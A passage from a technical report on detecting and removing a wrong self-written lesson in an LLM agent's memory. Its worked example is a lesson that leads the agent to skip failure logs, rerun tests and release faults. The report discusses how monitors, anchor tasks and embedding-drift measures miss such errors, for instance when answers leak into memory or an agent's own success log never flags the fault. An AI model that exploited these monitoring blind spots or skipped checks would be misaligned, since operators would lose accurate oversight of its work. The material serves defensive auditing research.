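| A memory's failure rate, from 5% to 25% (calculated) | Zhou and colleagues | 41 uses | One in about 160,000 uses |
| A simulated tool became unreliable | *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines* | 5 observations for the weakest signal, 1 for the strongest | Not estimated |
| A grader's instructions became stricter | Li | 370 items on one dataset, 205 on another | 2 in 60 unchanged streams |
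| A model's text became false | *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* | 12 tokens | About one in 100 tokens |

The second row is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a detector that always sounds an alarm has no delay. The other delays vary mainly because the size of the change varies. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) also applies CUSUM to agents, but to catch a failure during a single run. None of these experiments follows an agent over months of work to track a wrong lesson it wrote for itself.

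Şenol's experiment comes closest to showing an error that builds up from a system's own output. Three models kept track of things like budgets and stock levels through 100-turn conversations, with all their earlier replies in view. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns, even in conversations where the questions never got harder. When Şenol gave them a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation, their accuracy stayed at 65% to 71% after turn 20.

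CUSUM and four other detectors mostly failed to warn of the fall. They needed a stretch of normal behaviour to compare against, but the conversations chosen as normal had collapsed too. L-118 poses the same problem because it was wrong from its first day. A monitor with a baseline from February would treat a 15% defect rate on failed tests as normal.

Signals that don't require knowing the right answer were no better. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 94% to 98%. A wrong belief can make a model very consistent, so consistent answers don't show that an agent is working well.

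### Telling a bad lesson from other causes

Something other than memory may trigger even a well-timed alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other things that can shift, including the model, the requests, the retrieved documents and the tools. An operator can separate most of these from changes in memory by running the current model on the same anchor tasks with three memory stores: the live one, a frozen copy from a known date, and an empty one as the no-memory baseline.

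| Live memory | Frozen copy | No memory | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Steady | Something the agent stored after the copy's date |
| Falls | Falls | Steady | Older lessons that have gone out of date, or that a new model applies differently |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The model, the tools or the grading |
| Steady | Steady | Steady, but defects rise in real work | A different mix of tasks, or a fault the anchor tasks don't cover |

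The frozen copy has to be older than the lesson. A copy from February already contains L-118, so it would do as badly as the live memory. Keeping copies from several dates avoids guessing when the wrong lesson was added.

The best-scoring version so far is a poor standard for judging a new one, because if ten stored versions are equally good, an eleventh that is just as good has about a 91% chance of scoring below the best of them. *MemSkill* (2026) uses this standard when it decides whether to undo an update.

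The choice of anchor tasks matters even more. A random sample of 200 past releases would include about 20 failed tests, three of them caused by the collision in the checkout code. With L-118, the agent would release two of those three faults and lose one point. Suppose the operator instead chose 50 failures caused by the network and 50 caused by collisions. The agent would then release about 33 of the 50 collision faults, and its score would drop by 33 points in a single run. A well-chosen set can reveal in a day a problem that would take most of a year to show up in the monthly defect rate, but someone has to know which kinds of failure to include.

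Running the same tasks on the same model and changing only the memory is an established design. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) compares stores saved after 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 tasks, and separately measures whether the agent gets worse at tasks it did earlier. Zhu and colleagues use a smaller version of the idea in AgingBench, where they compare facts that changed with facts that never did. With 100 anchor tasks and three stores, one round takes 300 runs. Five repeats would take 1,500, more than the deployment agent's real work in a month, so an operator might repeat only the rounds that look suspicious.

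**Model changes.** Before the company switches to a new model, it should run the old and new models with all three stores. Otherwise, it will have no baseline for the new model's first scores, and it may not notice if a lesson that the old model mostly ignored starts doing harm.

The grader must also be checked. Li's method uses a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, and has the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. The answers never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader. With 200 answers and one rescored after every five new items, the test detected a switch to a newer model in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 answers and one rescored after every 20 new items, it detected the switch only 7% of the time. For the deployment agent, the equivalent is a set of old releases with known defects, which would show whether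 the people assigning bug tickets had become stricter.

**Changes outside the agent.** A tool or service can change and make an old procedure fail. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts a stored procedure's assumptions about its environment and checks whether they still hold. The system raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, and found 76% of the known changes with its best model. It would help if the company replaced its network and L-118's original reason disappeared. It wouldn't reveal the condition that L-118 left out, because software can check only the assumptions that are in the text.

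**Changes in the mix of tasks.** Suppose a difficult project doubles the number of failed tests to 200 a month. Even if L-118 stays exactly as harmful as before, there will be 30 defects in those releases and 40 in the other 800, and the overall rate will rise from 6% to 7%. To remove this effect, the auditor can calculate

R = Σ wₖrₖ

where rₖ is the current defect rate for each kind of task, and wₖ is that kind's share of the work in a fixed reference month. With the original shares, R is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5%, which is still 6%.

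Recent releases look better than they are when defects take time to surface. If only half of all defects surface within a month, one-month-old releases with a true defect rate of 15% will appear to have a rate of 7.5%. The simplest remedy is to score every release at the same age. Waiting 60 days for each result would lengthen the CUSUM's delay from 17 days to about 11 weeks. Entering defects as soon as they arrive but waiting 60 days to call a release sound would push the score up wrongly, because defects would be counted before sound releases of the same age.

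An auditor can observe changes in behaviour much sooner than changes in outcomes. Suppose the agent left the failure log unopened after 10% of failed tests before the lesson and after 95% afterwards (both figures are illustrative). An alarm that goes off after three unopened logs in a row would usually do so within the first few failed tests, while the old habits would trigger it by chance only about once in 1,100 failed tests. The alarm doesn't show that the new habit does harm, but it gives the auditor a reason to test for harm ten or eleven weeks before the defects would.

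### When anchor tasks leak into memory

Anchor tasks stop working if the agent can learn their answers. Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) describe how this can happen in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* Their agent converts database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL and stores lessons as it works. After each of seven batches, they froze its memory and tested it on the same 367 tasks each time, never writing the results back to memory. The score rose from 0.141 to 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means closer to a reference answer.

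An audit then found that 72% of the test tasks had the same reference answer as a training task. The separation checks had compared task identifiers but not answers. Across the whole test set, one version of the memory raised the score by 0.015 over the no-memory baseline. On the 103 tasks without a shared answer, the gain was 0.002, which was within the margin of error. A simple program that copied the answer to the most similar training task scored 0.222, higher than any version of the agent.

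The researchers also recorded what changed in the memory at each step. Until the last batch, it contained no successful example that had passed their checks. Part of the improvement came when the agent switched strategy on every task at once, and another part came when a single new example appeared in the prompts for 97% of the tests. Neither change looks much like steadily growing knowledge. An auditor who tracks only the anchor score could misread a falling curve in the same way. Recording how much of the retrieved material changes between rounds would help avoid this mistake.

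Leaked answers can hide a wrong lesson from an audit. If the agent has a note about the exact checkout collision used as an anchor task, it will handle that task correctly and still release other collisions. Before each round, the operator should search the store for the anchor tasks' answers as well as their names, and report the score separately for tasks with no match. Replacing some anchor tasks each year also helps, as long as the old and new sets overlap for a few rounds so the operator can compare their scores.

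The evaluation must not change the memory. It should run on a copy of the store, with consolidation turned off, and save its episodes where the agent and its nightly job can't read them. Blocking new lessons isn't enough, because some systems keep a memory longer when the agent has used it recently. Anchor runs that retrieve L-118 from the live store every week could prevent it from expiring.

### Measuring change in the text itself

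All of these methods need outcomes, which are slow and expensive to collect. A cheaper idea is to measure how far the wording of the memory has moved. In their Stability and Safety Governed Memory framework (SSGM), published in March 2026, Lam and colleagues define drift as

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

Here M is the current memory, K is the truth it should reflect, E converts text into an embedding, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Since nobody has K in written form, the paper suggests using a permanent log of raw observations instead.

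Lam and colleagues also offer a theorem that if each rewrite adds at most ε of drift, T rewrites can add up to Tε, but correcting the memory against the log every N rewrites keeps the total to about Nε. With weekly rewrites, an ε of 0.01 and a correction every four weeks, the limit after a year is about 0.04, compared with 0.52 without corrections. The arithmetic is sound, but the theorem assumes that each correction brings the memory back close to the truth, which is difficult to do. They present the practical benefits as hypotheses for others to test.

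A serious error can also produce only a small distance. "Rerun the test if the log shows a network timeout" and "rerun the test unless the log shows a network timeout" share nearly all their words and would probably have similar embeddings, yet they give opposite instructions. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that embedding similarity can miss contradictions. It also notes that agreement between successive versions of a memory doesn't make it correct, because each version is partly copied from the last. Measuring the whole store at once makes such errors even harder to detect, since one changed sentence among 2,000 lessons will barely change the total.

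The log is the bigger problem for L-118. The lesson fairly summarizes the reruns recorded there, so its measured drift would be low from the start. If an engineer corrected the lesson to "investigate before rerunning", it would match the log less closely, and its measured drift might well go up.

Embedding distance is still useful for deciding what to read first, because a lesson whose embedding has moved far since its last review probably deserves another look. A short distance is no reason to skip a lesson. It would be safer to have software flag any edit that adds or removes "if", "unless", "only" or "not", however little the embedding moves.

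## Removing a wrong lesson and scheduling the checks

Suppose that by mid-April, paired runs have confirmed that the rerun lesson, L-118, is harmful. The agent could relearn the lesson after it is deleted, because about 300 episodes now show the agent rerunning a failed test and carrying on, and its release checklist repeats the habit. Removing the lesson for good takes five steps. The operator suspends the lesson, finds everything derived from it, decides which episodes may still count as evidence, corrects or deletes the lesson, and then reruns the tests while watching for the same rule to reappear in different words. Each experiment below tests only part of this procedure.

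### Suspending the lesson and everything built on it

Suspending a lesson means hiding it from the agent without destroying it. The operator should export the lesson's history first, because some services discard old versions soon after a deletion. The operator should also pause consolidation, which could otherwise write the lesson again that night. On Anthropic's hosted agents, the lesson has to go into a separate memory store that the agent's sessions don't load. Moving it to an archive folder in the same store wouldn't hide it, because the agent gets the whole store as a directory.

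When a wrong lesson is removed, its descendants, the items derived from it, should be removed at the same moment. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six existing memory systems, between 69.8% and 94.3% of affected items stayed available to the agent after someone deleted or corrected an item, or after a tool it described changed. The paper's own system first withdraws every descendant, then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid and puts back only replacements that pass a check. It left no affected items available, though this follows from the design if the provenance record is complete. After a deletion, it put back 22.4% of the items it considered repairing on one benchmark and 5.1% on another, so an operator should expect to lose most of what was derived from a deleted lesson.

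Real provenance records have gaps, and Ding and colleagues point out that consolidation tends to destroy the links that tracing depends on. A copy that tracing misses can matter a lot. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), researchers corrupted material that an agent rewrote into its memory overnight. At the 40% corruption level, when an answer appeared in several places and at least one copy was intact, the agent got 79% of questions right if the corrupted copies were random text, but only 40% if they held a plausible wrong detail. These results come from two different, fairly small sets of questions (57 and 67). Still, adding a correct note beside the old checklist probably wouldn't be enough.

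### Which episodes still count as evidence

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable rule. An item influenced by a faulty memory may stay only if at least one of its sources is independent of that memory. Influenced items don't count as evidence for one another, so the 300 reruns can't support the checklist.

The rule is deliberately lenient and keeps a whole item if one clean source supports any part of it. If the checklist also cited an engineer's note that every release needs a second approver, the rerun step would stay too, even though the note doesn't support it. An auditor should therefore apply the rule to each instruction separately.

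| Episodes | What they can still show |
|---|---|
| The six from before the lesson | How often a failed test passes on a second run, and whether the releases were safe once late outcomes are known |
| About 300 under the lesson | The causes of failures, from saved logs, and the defect rate, from late tickets |
| Any where software hid the lesson and its copies | What the agent does without it, and what happens next |

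The agent shouldn't retrieve or consolidate the middle group, because it could copy the habit, but the auditor still needs that group. Repairing the memory doesn't fix software that has already shipped. At a 15% defect rate, those 300 releases contain about 45 defects, some of which nobody has reported yet, so an engineer should search the saved failure logs for signs of the collision.

### Correcting the lesson or deleting it

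*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared correct, wrong and missing records on 150 coding tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, the researchers changed only the record stating whether a branch of the code is protected against forced changes.

The StateWise system looks for wrong records before the agent acts. It removes or changes one record at a time to see which ones alter the planned action. It then checks those records against the live system or asks the developer, saves any correction, and has the agent plan again. If it can't confirm or correct a record that alters the plan, the agent stops.

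| Target record | Correct and safe outcomes | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong at first, repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the wrong record prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored little of the agent's ability to do the work. StateWise's 93.3% score overstates what replacing the record achieves alone, since it is higher than the score with a correct record from the start. StateWise's other steps, such as its final check of the new plan, probably explain the difference. The 35-point gap between having a correct record and having none is a fairer estimate of replacement's effect. With zero unsafe actions in 150 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

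Corrections lasted across the few tasks that followed. In 32 four-task sequences, the agent succeeded on 92.7% of the later tasks after a repair, compared with 91.7% when the record was correct throughout. But an agent with no memory completed none of these tasks, so they evidently required the stored information, which puts deleting a record at a disadvantage.

L-118 is different because without it the agent would probably read the failure log. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) has a closer parallel. One agent had written in its notes that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent's score for building tall towers rose significantly.

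Correcting a lesson is still better than removing it when someone knows which condition it lacks. In the earlier experiment on lessons that endorsed an agent's own errors, correction raised task success more than removal did. Removing L-118 would make the agent investigate all 85 harmless timeouts a month. A corrected version could read, "If the failure log shows a network timeout that also affects unchanged services, rerun the test; otherwise investigate. Some tests that pass on a second run have found real faults."

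The last sentence is there because specific refutations seem to work better than general warnings. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports this result for agents that shared planted falsehoods. Its interventions cut false beliefs from 84.4% to as low as 27.8%, but none eliminated them. If nobody knows the right condition, the operator should delete the lesson and let the agent investigate until the evidence is clearer.

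### Checking that the lesson stays gone

The operator then repeats the refuting cases and the anchor tasks. If the agent still reruns tests blindly, the search probably missed a copy of the rule. Before switching consolidation back on, the operator can run it 20 times on a copy of the store and read the results. If the rule never returns, its chance of returning in any one round is probably below 14%. That is only modest reassurance for a job that runs every night, so the operator has to keep monitoring. The count of unopened failure logs is a better alarm than a search for "rerun", which would miss a rewording such as "a second attempt usually clears a failed build".

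A rule that comes back after being removed isn't always wrong. *SAGEAgent* (2026) describes an agent that decides which medical data to request when predicting patients' survival. Across five separate training runs, the system withdrew versions of a rule to request pathology after radiology 13 times, but a stable and effective version eventually survived in four of the runs. Each returning version of L-118 should therefore be tested again on the cases that refuted it, rather than blocked automatically.

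The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that any claim of recovery name the repaired and tested descendants, as well as those that remain out of reach. For L-118, the descendants out of reach might include notes on an engineer's own computer.

### Targeted repair or an old snapshot

Wang, Yu and colleagues also compared ways of repairing a memory after a failure. They planted faults in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks and told each method which memories were faulty. The fourth column is the product of the first two results, which gives the share of all cases that were right both after the repair and on a rerun.

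| Repair | Fixed at once | Of those, failed again | Fixed and still right | Good memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4 |
| Empty the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4 |
| Trace the fault and redo the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 6 |
| Let a model judge what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 10 |
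| Trace the fault and redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24 |

The paper emphasises the third row, which has the best immediate result, but two other methods produced more lasting repairs. For a lesson that has done harm for months, a more lasting repair seems worth the extra resources. The experiment provides little evidence about descendants, because 141 of the 143 memories that might have needed withdrawing had independent support, and the method withdrew none. These results also come from single runs with GPT-4o, an old model.

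Restoring a snapshot is less drastic than emptying the memory, because it keeps everything from before the snapshot's date. If the deployment agent writes ten lessons a month, restoring the 13 January snapshot would remove L-118, every hidden copy in the store, and about 30 other lessons. A reviewer could read those 30, at three minutes each, in an hour and a half and put back the sound ones. This approach may well be safer than targeted repair when the provenance is poor. The reruns must still stay out of consolidation, or the restored agent could learn the habit again.

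Restoring an earlier memory also requires a saved snapshot of it. The operator must export Anthropic's memory versions before they expire and, because there is no single restore command, write the old text back.

### Rules that could prevent the next one

Copilot's memories already expire after 28 days, but that period can restart whenever the agent uses a memory. GitHub tested the memory feature as a whole, so its trials don't show whether expiry helped.

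*Darwinian Memory* (2026) prunes memories by a score that combines recent use, failed checks and a usefulness term,

U(n) = ln(1 + n) + v_new

where n counts uses and v_new protects new entries for a while. L-118 would do well on all counts, since the agent uses it about three times a day and the rerun usually passes. A fixed expiry date that use can't extend would at least force a decision.

| Rule | Evidence so far | Likely effect on L-118 |
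|---|---|---|
| Delete after disuse | In products, with no separate test of its effect | None |
| Expire after 90 days regardless of use | Proposed | Lapses on 14 April |
| Retest before renewal | Proposed; researchers have tested the same method at entry | Fails if the cases include a collision |
| Restrict an untested lesson to the situations in its source episodes | Proposed; researchers have tested narrowing after a failed test | Covers only network timeouts |
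| Require several supporting episodes | Among the designs compared in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) | None, since it has six |
| Keep raw episodes | Tested, with better scores in most experiments | Lets an auditor find the missing condition |

Retesting every lesson would take far too many runs. With 300 lessons, each renewed twice in six months, and 80 runs per test, the company would need 48,000 runs, eight times the agent's real workload. It could instead retest only the lessons with the highest expected harm and have a person read the rest.

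Software should enforce the limits on an untested lesson, as it does in Tang and colleagues' method. Their method also stores each lesson with its test cases and later violations, which would make it easier to judge whether to renew the lesson.

The more a system consolidates at once, the harder it is to remove an error later without losing other memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which forgetting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when each one summarised a whole session, but 3.8% when each summarised four turns. The earlier finding, however, was that lessons written from larger batches were more useful, so a reasonable compromise is to consolidate in large batches but record which episodes support each sentence.

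### A six-month audit of the deployment agent

The following schedule is based on the evidence but has not been validated. It runs from 1 January to 30 June for an agent with about 300 lessons, so L-118 appears in the second week. The time estimates and the number of alarms are guesses.

| When | January and February | March to June | Six-month cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Build 100 anchor tasks and freeze a reviewed copy of the store | – | 20 hours |
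| At each write | Log the change; a person reads every new lesson; test the four a month that most affect costly choices | Same, but test two a month | 1,280 runs, 19 hours |
| Weekly | Count skipped checks and update the late-defect monitor; read the ten lessons with the highest expected cost | Same, but read the ten monthly | 6 hours |
| Monthly | Run the anchor tasks twice, with live, frozen and empty stores; read 20 random lessons and five planted ones | Same, but run the anchor tasks once | 2,400 runs, 7.5 hours |
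| After an alarm | Compare five versions of the store on the anchor tasks | Same | 1,000 runs and 16 hours for two alarms |

In total, the checks take about 4,700 runs and 70 hours of staff time, more than half of it spent preparing tests. The agent does 6,000 real tasks over the same period, so the runs are a serious expense, although many can be shortened by starting just after a failed test and stopping at the release decision. L-118 alone would cause about 56 extra defects by the end of June. If the audit prevented them all, it would save more staff time than it used, provided the average defect took more than about an hour and a quarter of work.

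If a lesson lets the agent skip a check, the software also hides that lesson on 10% of the tasks where it applies, unless hiding it would make the agent less careful.

Five things should trigger a closer test:

- a new lesson settles a costly choice without stating a condition
- the agent leaves three failure logs in a row unopened
- a task with the lesson hidden uncovers a real fault
- the live store scores ten points below the frozen copy
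- the late-defect monitor reaches its threshold

Software can suspend the lesson at once if the agent would be more careful without it. The engineer responsible for the service, not the model that wrote the lesson, should then decide whether to correct, delete or reinstate it.

The schedule has more checks early because, in the theory experiments, verified records helped most when researchers added them at the start. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) also supports early checks, though on a much smaller scale. When researchers altered an agent's plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the altered version to the end. The agent often noticed when they altered a fact it had established several steps earlier, because the original search results were still in the conversation. These are qualitative observations within single tasks, so they only weakly support a schedule that lasts months.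 Later checks are still necessary because some notes in the consolidation experiments improved for about 20 updates before they got worse.

### When each check would have raised an alarm

The weeks below count from 14 January, when the agent wrote L-118. The late-defect monitors wait 60 days before scoring each release.

| Check | First alarm | Extra defects by then |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the new lesson | Week 1, if the reviewer recognises the problem | 0 |
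| Refuting cases that include collisions | Week 1 | 0 |
| Count of unopened failure logs | Week 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| Anchor tasks, half of them collisions | Week 1 (19 January); week 3 if run monthly | 2; 6 if run monthly |
| Hiding the lesson on 10% of its tasks | Even odds by week 2, 80% by week 5 | 4 to 10 |
| Late defects after failed tests | About week 11; week 15 with a threshold suited to 300 lessons | 25 to 33 |
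| Late defects across all releases | Week 26, after the audit ends | 60 |
| Random monthly reading | 21% chance by the end of June | Up to 56 |
| The agent's own success log | Never | No limit |

The tests in the second and fourth rows benefit from hindsight, since both would have missed L-118 if their cases hadn't included a collision. Counting unopened logs doesn't require knowing about the collision. An operator can list the checks an agent should make, such as opening logs and asking for approval, without knowing which fault will get through if the agent skips one.

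A panel of models rereading the six source episodes would probably have approved the lesson, and a measure of how far its wording had moved would not have flagged it. Having a person review the lesson and running a trial that hides it are a better pair of checks, because the first depends on the person's judgment and the second on chance. If the reviewer misses 30% of wrong lessons and the trial misses 20% in its first month, both would miss L-118 only about 6% of the time.
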